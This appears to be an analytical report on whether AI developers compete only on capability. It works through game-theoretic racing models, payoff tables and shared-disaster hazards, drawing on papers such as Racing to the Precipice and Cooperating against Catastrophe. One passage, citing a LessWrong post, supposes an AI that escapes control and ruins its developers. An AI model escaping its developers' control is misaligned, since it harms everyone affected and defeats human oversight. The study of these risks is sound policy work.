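# Do AI developers compete on capability alone? How safety, trust and regulation change the strategy

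## What it means to say that only relative capability matters

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power, and this competition is usually described publicly as a race. A developer's relative capability is how capable its best model is compared with its rivals'. A constraint is a limit a developer places on its own speed, products or customers for safety or ethical reasons, such as testing a model for longer before release or refusing to sell it for some uses.

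A common argument against constraints is that a developer that holds back loses to one that doesn't, so its restraint changes who builds the technology without making it less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, attribute versions of this argument to Marc Andreessen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tyler Cowen, and treat it as an obstacle to the slower development that several heads of AI companies called for in September 2026. A more guarded version appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They write that firms investing heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that put speed first, and that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious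 rivals.

### Three claims in one argument

The argument needs three separate claims to get from "may" to "will": that the most capable developer takes most of the prize, that safety work slows a developer down, and that nothing besides relative capability affects who gains.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) fits all of this into a line of algebra. The paper is about two rival economies, but the formula reads just as well for two companies:

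$$U_i = m_i - \psi m_j$$

Here $m_i$ is one side's capability, $m_j$ is the rival's, and $\psi$ is a positive number that measures how much the rival's capability lowers the first side's score. Suppose $\psi$ = 0.5 and both sides start at a capability of 10, so each scores 5. If one side pauses for safety while the other climbs to 12, the side that paused drops to 4 and the rival rises to 7. The paper presents the slowing effect of safety work as conditional ("if alignment acts as a drag"). The formula has no term for customers' trust, legal penalties or disasters, and leaving them out is an assumption that evidence could overturn.

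The claims can fail one at a time, and a little bookkeeping shows what each failure does to the price of a constraint. Let *d* be the months of progress that a constraint costs a developer, *k* the profit it loses for each month it falls behind, and *g* whatever the constraint earns or loses by any other route. Then

net cost = *k* × *d* − *g*.

Suppose a developer delays a model by two months for extra testing, at a cost of $50 million a month. If nothing else matters, the delay costs $100 million. If the testing also wins $30 million of business from cautious customers, the net cost is $70 million, and if it wins $130 million, the developer gains $30 million.

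The size of *k* depends on whether the leader takes most of the prize. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that it might, because network effects, data and scarce talent could let the first developer to reach advanced capabilities capture the whole market. He concedes that the release of strong models by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in early 2025 suggested that a lead can erode. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, are more doubtful. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait until the rules are clearer, and these advantages often outweigh those of being first. They add that AI development may be a perpetual race with no finishing line, in which a developer that delays loses some time in the lead rather than the whole prize.

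Some early market data also support this. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) followed three releases on OpenRouter, a service through which software makers send requests to many developers' models. Customers took up the better models within weeks, which supports the idea that capability attracts customers. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash overtook the other models without a matching fall in their use, a new Claude model drew mainly on users of older Claude models, and four popular applications each used several developers' models at once. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so these data probably understate how well a leader can keep its customers elsewhere. Still, on this evidence, a developer whose constraint puts it a few weeks behind loses some sales but keeps most of its market.

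Whether *d* is above zero is an engineering question. Formal models often assume that it is. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that follow safety procedures pay a cost and move at speed 1, while those that ignore them pay nothing and move faster. Researchers who train models have tried to measure the loss, which they call a safety tax or alignment tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that its method, adding synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, has only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) surveys several kinds of evidence and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

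If a safety method puts a developer at no disadvantage, the developer can adopt it even in a winner-take-all race. But these studies cover only one kind of disadvantage, the ability a model loses in training. Askell and colleagues list others, including money spent on testing, delay, and lost revenue from products a company declines to build, such as certain facial recognition systems. Better training methods can't recover the revenue from a customer the developer has turned away. In the terms used above, a refused contract is a loss in *g*, and it can hurt even a company with the best models in the world.

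The remaining claim is that nothing else counts, meaning that *g* is zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can push developers to take risks they would rather avoid, but points out that incentives, liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. When *g* is positive, a constraint sets a developer back less than the lost progress alone would suggest, and may even benefit it overall. How large *g* can be depends partly on the speed of AI progress. Askell and colleagues argue that if one system put its owner years ahead of everyone else, market discipline and liability might have little effect, because the owner could profit from its advantage without waiting for customers or courts to react. People who expect such a sudden leap have a better reason to think only capability matters than people who expect developers to keep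 selling successive models to the same customers.

### The argument as a game

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the argument exact. Two developers each choose whether to hold back for safety or to race, and each outcome has a payoff for each developer, a number for how good it is for that developer. The numbers below come from *Against racing to AGI*, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use them to set out a view they reject. They write about states racing to build AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task, and they warn that only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Developer A's payoff comes first in each cell.

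| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for holding back and 2 for racing. Racing is A's dominant strategy because it gives A more whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2. This outcome is the table's only equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Yet both developers would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. A game with this ordering of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. If one developer adopts a constraint while its rival stays free (unilateral restraint), it falls from 2 to 0. A common rule that binds both raises each from 2 to 3.

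If two developers hold back equally, or race equally, neither gains on the other. If only relative capability mattered, the payoffs for mutual restraint (3) and mutual racing (2) would therefore be equal. Racing would still be the dominant strategy, but racing together would leave the developers no worse off than holding back together, and any damage would fall on outsiders. The gap between 3 and 2 assumes that a joint race also hurts the developers, through risk or wasted spending. Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma therefore assumes that something besides relative capability matters to them. Askell and colleagues make this assumption when they describe companies that all cut corners and end up in much the same positions with riskier systems.

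The game changes if customers desert a developer that races while its rival is careful, so that racing alone brings 2.5 instead of 4. If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back too and only 2.5 by racing, but if B races, A still does better to race. Both holding back and both racing are now equilibria, and A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the same payoff only from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the first state to build such an AI could dominate the rest. A player whose rival holds back then gets 3 whether it races or not, so restraint by both becomes an equilibrium.

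A shared loss can have the same effect. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a developer whose AI may escape control and ruin both the developer and its rival. If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, then at a 10% chance of ruin, building alone is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as if nobody built. Above 10%, a developer prefers to stop if it trusts its rival to stop too, but that trust is hard to establish. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries and finds that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of rushing outweigh the benefit of being first, though the countries may race even then.

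Unilateral restraint requires a stronger incentive, a reward that the careful developer receives whatever its rival does. If we add 1.5 to every payoff for holding back in the original table, restraint beats racing against a careful rival (4.5 to 4) but still loses against a racing one (1.5 to 2). If we add 2.5 instead, restraint wins in both cases (5.5 to 4 and 2.5 to 2), so no agreement is necessary. The reward must exceed 2, which is what a developer gives up in the original table by holding back against a rival that races.

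### Who pays for safety

Whether customers will offer such a reward depends on whom the safety protects. Buyer safety benefits the customer directly, through reliability, privacy or predictable behaviour. A company that uses a model to write software loses money when the code is faulty, so it has a reason to pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Third-party safety protects people outside the sale. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets people create non-consensual intimate imagery. The victims bear the harm, and a customer who wants the images is unlikely to pay extra for a model that refuses to make them.

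Some safety measures protect both customers and outsiders. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered the people in the cars and pedestrians. Drivers want good brakes for their own safety, and pedestrians benefit without paying for them. An AI developer can likewise hope to recover the cost of a safeguard that protects its customers as well as outsiders. Where only outsiders benefit, sales are unlikely to cover the cost, so a developer that wants the safeguard has reason to ask for a rule that applies to all developers. Microsoft did this with facial recognition when it called for regulation that would require every company to invest in reducing the technology's risks.

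Even safety that protects buyers earns a developer nothing if buyers cannot see it. Askell and colleagues compare complex AI models to aviation software, which passengers cannot check. Customers can learn from failures, but this is a poor method when a failure might be irreversible. Customers also have little reason to pay extra to prevent a catastrophe that would hit them along with everyone else, because one purchase barely changes the risk. Liability is limited too, since a developer cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

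The capability-only view leaves out shared hazards, customers' trust, staff and regulatory position. A shared hazard, the risk of a disaster that would hit every developer whoever caused it, can make it unprofitable for a leader to go faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Customers' trust can move sales from a faster developer to a safer one. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers split the market in proportion to their speed, but one that the public catches ignoring safety sells nothing. A careless developer twice as fast as its careful rival therefore expects two thirds of the market if it is never caught, but only one third if it has a 50% chance of being caught. Staff matter because technology workers have shown that they care about the social effects of what they build, and a developer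 that drives away its researchers loses the source of its capability. Regulatory position, meaning what a developer may sell, where and to whom, and how regulators regard it, can keep a better product out of a market altogether. Askell and colleagues think that rules, liability and market pressure together are the most likely reason why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, have not raced each other to the bottom on safety.

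## Models in which the most capable developer wins

Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied this kind of model to AI, and many later papers build on it. In the model, several developers compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. The winner's AI either works or causes a disaster that ruins everybody, and the probability of disaster depends on how many precautions the winner took.

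### Capability minus safety

Each developer has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = *c* − *s*,

and the developer with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own safety level.

A developer gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the developer gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, measures how much it dislikes a rival's safe victory. At *e* = 0 the developer doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity is also high, even without hatred, when losing would leave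 a developer badly exposed, and low when little is at stake, as in a race to build the next fighter jet.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up the gap by cutting precautions. Overtaking is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to the rival, since that is the chance that its AI would then work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival stays behind as long as

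(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, and Emery-Xu and colleagues recover it as a special case of a more general model.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the rival could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.2, and a nearly 20% chance of success is better than the zero it gets for losing. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. The rival now gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win, and it couldn't get more than that by overtaking.

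In both cases the leader wins, as it would have if no developer had cut precautions. Cutting its own precautions only preserves the lead it already had.

### Why rivals, enmity and information add danger

To compare whole races rather than single ones, Armstrong and colleagues draw each developer's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability matter much more than anything a developer could gain by skimping on safety. They then solve the race for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

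| Developers | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra developers add danger mainly because they narrow the gap between the top two. When μ is 1, that gap averages a third with two developers and a sixth with five, and a smaller lead leaves less room for safety. The exception is when developers know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak developers then take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* does not include budgets, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed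 pool of resources from safety towards speed.

Enmity between developers makes losing worse, so a developer will accept more risk to win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared discoveries, joint projects and mergers.

The formula for the leader's safety also implies that a bigger lead is always safer, which depends on assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that the loser's tests can also cause one, every developer invests less in safety because its own care protects it less. They also describe a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap raises the risk if enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, likewise finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology.

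Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capability can make developers less cautious. A developer that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, might already be ahead. Cutting precautions would make its own AI more dangerous in a race it might have won anyway, so it is more careful. A developer that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting precautions. When all capabilities are public, a strong developer also cuts them if it sees a rival close behind.

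Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the race. With private knowledge, a risky winner is possible only if every developer is weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. With public knowledge, a risky winner is possible whenever the top two developers are close. But when enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge is safer (42% against 56% in the table), because weak developers can see that they are too far behind for taking risks to be worthwhile.

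In *Racing to the Precipice*, the developer with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a lead only raises the probability of winning, and they call the strength of this effect decisiveness. In their simulation of two states with an enmity of 0.9, publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous if decisiveness is above about 6 and safer if it is lower. At that threshold, a state with a lead of 0.3 wins about 86% of the time.

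Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Public knowledge of Soviet production would have shown that there was no need to hurry. In the second case, public knowledge sped up the competition. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, proved that the Soviet Union was ahead, with the United States close behind, and this set off the space race. The researchers picked both cases to fit their model, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

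AI developers face the same problem when they warn others about danger. A laboratory can credibly report a dangerous capability only if it has seen one, so competitors can infer from the report how far it has got. Ding (2026) finds in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often for this reason. If a laboratory's only reward for a warning is a lower chance of a shared accident, it will still give one, but only if that benefit outweighs the danger from speeding up its rival.

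This doesn't mean that developers should keep everything secret. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that in Armstrong and colleagues' model each developer chooses only once, so none can respond to seeing a rival slow down. News that a rival has stopped, unlike news that it is close behind, can make it safe to stop too.

### Many rounds and one big prize

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues model the race as a series of many rounds. In each round, a developer can play safe, which costs a fee and gives it a speed of 1, or play unsafe, which costs nothing and gives it a higher speed *v*. The developers share a small income each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish the race wins a much larger prize, which they split if they finish together.

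In each round, a developer that plays unsafe has some chance of being found out by the public and earning nothing for that round. A developer that never takes precautions also has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has won.

In the main example, the prize is 10,000, the race lasts 100 rounds and *v* is 1.5. The prize is worth 100 per round. Developers also share an income of 4 per round, which is small enough to ignore for now. Two safe developers split the prize and get 50 each per round. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast, so each gets 75 per round if there is no disaster, or 75 × (1 − *p*) on average. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, for an average of 150 × (1 − *p*) per round, and the safe one gets nothing.

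Both developers do better if both are safe when 50 is more than 75 × (1 − *p*). In general this requires

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*,

which is 33% when *v* = 1.5.

That doesn't mean they will be safe. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing better. A strategy usually spreads if it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Safe play earns (50 + 0)/2 = 25. Unsafe play earns (150 + 75)/2 × (1 − *p*), or 112.5 × (1 − *p*). Safe play therefore spreads only if

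*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*),

which is 78% when *v* = 1.5.

| Chance of disaster | Each gets if both are safe | Each gets if both are unsafe | Unsafe developer gets against a safe one | Which play spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe |

Between 33% and 78%, all the developers would be better off if they were all safe, yet unsafe play takes over. At 60%, the game is the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, since a developer gets more by racing whatever its rival does. At 70%, it is a stag hunt, in which a developer whose rival is safe gets 50 for being safe too and 45 for racing. Unsafe play still spreads because a safe developer gets nothing if its rival races.

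Starting safe and then copying the rival's last move doesn't help. By the time the copier reacts, the unsafe developer is already ahead and, in this model, wins the whole prize. Safe play spreads less easily with more developers. With five, it spreads only if the chance of disaster is above 94%, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat the other four.

These figures come from a model in which every developer is equally likely to race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* reruns the game on networks where a few developers have far more connections than the rest, and finds much less unsafe play under almost all conditions. Placing developers on a grid, where each has four neighbours, hardly changes the result. Real technology companies have very unequal numbers of connections, so the model with equally connected developers probably exaggerates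 how far unsafe play would spread.

"Better for all" has a narrow meaning here too, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. They therefore advise against enforcing safety when the risk of disaster is below 33%. At a 30% risk, two unsafe developers get 52.5 each instead of 50, so by this measure a 5% gain in profit justifies the risk. If the disaster also hurt people outside the race, counting their losses would make safety worthwhile at a much lower risk.

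### Where the cost of safety enters

*Racing to the Precipice* scores each developer as *c* − *s*, its capability minus its level of safety, and the score alone decides who wins. Each unit of safety therefore lowers a developer's score by one unit. In the model, making an AI more reliable doesn't make it more capable, and there are no customers who prefer careful developers or regulators who stop careless ones. Developers take precautions only because of the possibility of disaster, which affects the value of winning but not who wins.

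The score a developer loses for each unit of safety can vary. If it lost only half a unit, the leader in the first example could double its safety from 0.3 to 0.6, which is equivalent to doubling μ. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where reducing safety gains a developer little. As the score lost per unit of safety approaches zero, even a tiny lead is enough for complete safety. However, no value of μ lets a developer raise its score by being safer.

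*To regulate or not* makes this assumption by setting the fee for safe play above zero and the speed of unsafe play above 1. A developer can gain from safe play only through detection, which gives it the whole income of any round in which its unsafe rival is caught. But an unsafe developer never loses its speed or the final prize for being caught. In the short race, a developer caught in every round would lose a few points of income per round and still take a prize worth 150.

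The thresholds of the short race do not change if the disaster also hits safe developers, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has almost no payoff left for the disaster to reduce.

Newer models often keep the same assumption and state it openly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the winner takes everything and that safety testing slows a developer down. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues allow catastrophe to be far worse than losing in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), but they still treat safety as "a tax on capability". In one of their outcomes, the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the weaker state races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake.

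### How much depends on the prize

Armstrong and colleagues deliberately left these factors out. They say that their model is for technologies where arriving first brings a large advantage, list refinements they omitted, and argue that the simple version is useful enough. The simplification is reasonable if the first powerful AI would let its owner dominate everyone else before customers or courts could react.

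One way to test this defence is to keep the cost of safety fixed and change only the prize, as Han and colleagues do when they lengthen the race to a million rounds. The prize is then so far away that the income from each round matters more. At a 60% chance of disaster, unsafe play takes over in the short race and safe play in the long one, although unsafe developers are equally fast in both.

Detection also starts to matter in the long race. If nobody is ever caught, developers that are always safe take over from those that are always unsafe only when the chance of disaster is above 64%. If unsafe developers are caught in half of all rounds, safe developers take over at any level of risk. When nobody is caught, developers that copy their rival's last move spread at any risk above 25%, but the model favours this strategy by leaving out the risk of disaster in rounds when the copier plays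 unsafe.

Sharing the prize has a similar effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by having every developer promise to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose the winner must give away half, and every developer values the donations as highly as winning the money. Effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.5, and a developer with a lead of 0.3 can raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.6. If developers value the donations only 60% as highly as winning, safety rises only to 0.48. The promise also has to hold once the winner is powerful enough to break it, a problem that Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

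Models of states give similar results. Roussel and colleagues find that when the winner's advantage is smaller, a state needs less fear of catastrophe to prefer a mutual pause. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually safer when a small lead is less likely to decide them. These models are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But in all of them, safety slows a developer down, and the developer gives it up only if the prize also goes mostly to whoever is ahead.

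Whether AI offers such a prize is an empirical question. Dasdan notes that the winner-take-all assumption could fail if several developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if the winner can't keep it exclusive because of spies, independent discovery or the spread of the technology. In the OpenRouter data in the previous section, customers kept using several developers' models after a better one came out. That looks more like the long race, with income in every round, though it doesn't rule out a sudden leap later. Someone who argues that accepting any constraint means losing the race therefore has to show that such a leap is coming, and that it is close enough to outweigh years of ordinary sales.

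Developers may also mistakenly believe there is such a prize and act on that belief. *To regulate or not* warns that believing in a race can bring about its consequences even if the race isn't real. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can lead to needless risks, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. As it became clearer that a bomb was possible, the United States turned to secrecy and speed, partly for fear that Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he would have done nothing for the bomb.

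## Models in which a disaster would hit every developer

Even if profit depends only on capability, a developer can gain by slowing down when racing risks a disaster that would end every developer's profits. The models in the previous section also include disasters, but in those models a developer that slows down usually just loses the prize. In some newer models, developers watch each other and can react, so slowing down may lead a rival to do the same.

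Like the earlier models, these come from work on patent races. Glenn Loury in 1979, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980, asked how the number of competing firms affects the speed of research when each firm makes a single investment decision. Later in the 1980s, economists including Drew Fudenberg, Christopher Harris and John Vickers let firms observe their rivals' progress and respond to it, and studied when a firm that has fallen behind gives up and when it overtakes the leader. In those models, a firm's research could hurt its rivals only by helping the firm beat them, whereas the AI models add a danger that grows with the research.

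### A race against a safety line

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two developers that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A developer's capability is the sum of its past progress, and its profit is

$$\text{profit}_i = e^{aA_i - bA_j}$$

where $A_i$ is its own capability, $A_j$ is its rival's, and $a$ is larger than $b$. A developer's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. Because $a$ is larger, equal progress makes both richer.

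A safety line, which stands for the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed $q$ between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable of the two models is on or below the line. Once it rises above the line, there is a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both developers' profits. The developers care only about those lost profits. If they also cared about the damage to everyone else, they would be more willing to slow down.

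Suppose that $a$ is 0.3, $b$ is 0.2, the safety line rises at half of racing speed, and developers discount future profits at 0.15 a year. Both developers start on the line, and the hazard is the same at any height above it. If both pace, staying on the line, their profits grow at 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.05 a year with no risk, so pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times their current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow at 0.1 a year but may end at any time, so with a hazard of $h$ racing is worth 1/(0.05 + $h$) times their current yearly profit. Pacing and racing are worth the same when $h$ is 0.05.

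| Hazard per year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 4 | 10 | Pacing only |

The 0.05 threshold comes from comparing what the developers get if both race with what they get if both pace. The full equilibrium test, which is whether either developer would gain by changing its own speed from any starting position, gives a second threshold of 0.15.

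Both thresholds come from comparing lost growth with avoided danger. A developer that slows from racing speed to the speed of the safety line loses 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 a year of its own profit growth. If its rival slows down too, it regains 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 because the rival is no longer gaining on it, so the net loss is 0.05. Joint pacing is therefore worthwhile when the hazard is above 0.05. Above 0.15, a developer that is ahead benefits from slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, because the leader alone determines how far the most capable model gets above the line.

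Between the thresholds, the game is the stag hunt from the start of the report. If two developers are level and one races, the other would lose ground by slowing down and wouldn't reduce the danger, because the racing developer's model is now the most capable.

Below 0.05, both developers prefer the joint race, so they face no dilemma. An agreement to slow down would cost each developer money, and only people outside the industry would have a reason to want it.

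Fudenberg and Koh also work out how pacing begins when one developer is ahead. The follower races to catch up, and if the leader is on the safety line, it moves along the line until the two are level. The leader gives up its lead in return for a safe future in which both pace. If the leader is already far above the line, it may prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of stalled growth and continued danger. The case for stopping therefore weakens as a race goes on. With a hazard of 0.10, two level developers in the example would pause only if safety could catch up within about 3.2 years.

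Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because it lets developers advance safely at a higher speed. If the line rose at 0.8 of racing speed instead of 0.5, the thresholds in the example would fall to 0.02 and 0.06. A hazard of 0.10 would then rule out permanent racing.

### Hidden progress and broken trust

In the setup described so far, each developer can see exactly how capable its rival is. In practice, developers train models that they don't release for some time. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals can't see it. A developer can then race in secret, and by the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the first developer has a lead that it will keep.

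In the example, pacing can last with a delay of up to about 5.8 years if the hazard is 0.10, but only about 2 years if it is 0.07. The rates are invented, so the direction of the effect matters more than the number of years. The closer the hazard is to the lower threshold, the less secrecy there can be if an agreement is to last. Above the upper threshold, pacing can last however long the delay is. The researchers suggest that developers could gain by letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, follow their internal progress.

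Their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, starts from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In this model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a developer that stops can never start again. They also assume that the danger comes only from developing the technology, so the danger ends when both developers have stopped.

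If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, the race has an upper limit. A developer that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. The race also has a lower limit, the point at which a developer would stop if its rival had made no progress.

One of their examples uses a logit contest, a formula that divides a prize according to the difference between the contestants' scores. Each developer's share is

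$$\text{share}_i = \frac{e^{\gamma x_i}}{e^{\gamma x_1} + e^{\gamma x_2}}$$

where $x$ is a developer's technology and $\gamma$ measures how much a lead matters. At $\gamma = 0$ the shares are equal whatever happens, and as $\gamma$ grows the leader takes almost everything. The hazard in the example starts at 0.2 and rises as the technology advances. With $\gamma = 0$ both developers stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. With $\gamma = 1$ they may continue until it reaches 0.8. A fight over market share can therefore carry developers well past the point at which they would otherwise stop, but the shared hazard still stops them eventually.

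This limit can disappear if developers learn too late that a rival has stopped. Stopping first is then not worth the risk, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. Both developers could still stop together, but neither can bring that about alone. If they learn of a stop sooner, every equilibrium ends with both stopping, though slightly past the limit because each would prefer the other to stop first.

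Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop can do more damage than a delay in learning that it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each developer might be of a type that never stops. If the chance of facing a rational rival is low enough, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If that chance is intermediate, rational developers may either stop immediately or never stop. Somewhat faster monitoring can then make things worse, because it tempts each developer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping at the same time. Only much faster monitoring makes it worthwhile to stop first.

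These results depend on the assumptions that stopping is permanent and that the danger ends when development does. If developers could resume, the threat of doing so could keep a race going past the upper limit, or could persuade both developers to stop earlier. If a dangerous model remained a threat after everyone had stopped, a high but constant hazard would give developers no reason to stop, because they would face it either way.

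*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the prospect of a shared disaster need not deter a developer from deploying first. Suppose a working AI would be worth 100 to the first to deploy it and nothing to the loser, and deployment costs 10. The AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, with a loss of 200 for each side, and otherwise it works. Deploying is worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, while letting the rival deploy is worth −100. Deploying is better by 40, and would still be better by 40 if each side's loss were 2,000, because a disaster is equally likely whoever deploys.

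The calculation is correct, but it assumes that if the first developer waits, its rival will still deploy at the same moment and with the same risk, so waiting can't prevent a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, waiting can prevent one, either because the developer that slows down is the leader or because its rival responds. A shared disaster deters a developer only to the extent that its own choice changes the chance of the disaster.

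A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has another reason to race. If it puts its own chance of causing the disaster at 40% and its rival's at 50%, getting there first reduces its expected loss by 0.1 × 200 = 20. This reason grows stronger as the disaster gets worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that above a critical market size, firms race to build human-level AI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

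### What a contest adds to a shared hazard

The economist Li Gan quantifies these forces in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026. The model covers three developers during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the programming behind AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months. Each developer uses 5% of it for safety research, a fixed share of its own choosing for capability research, and the rest to serve customers.

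Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A slower developer therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, although it also spends longer at that level. If any of the three developers causes a disaster, all three lose their businesses. Otherwise, each keeps a business worth, say, 1, and one also wins a prize worth 3.

In this model, a logit contest based on arrival dates decides who wins the prize, so arriving first improves a developer's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. With three developers, one that arrives a year before the other two wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

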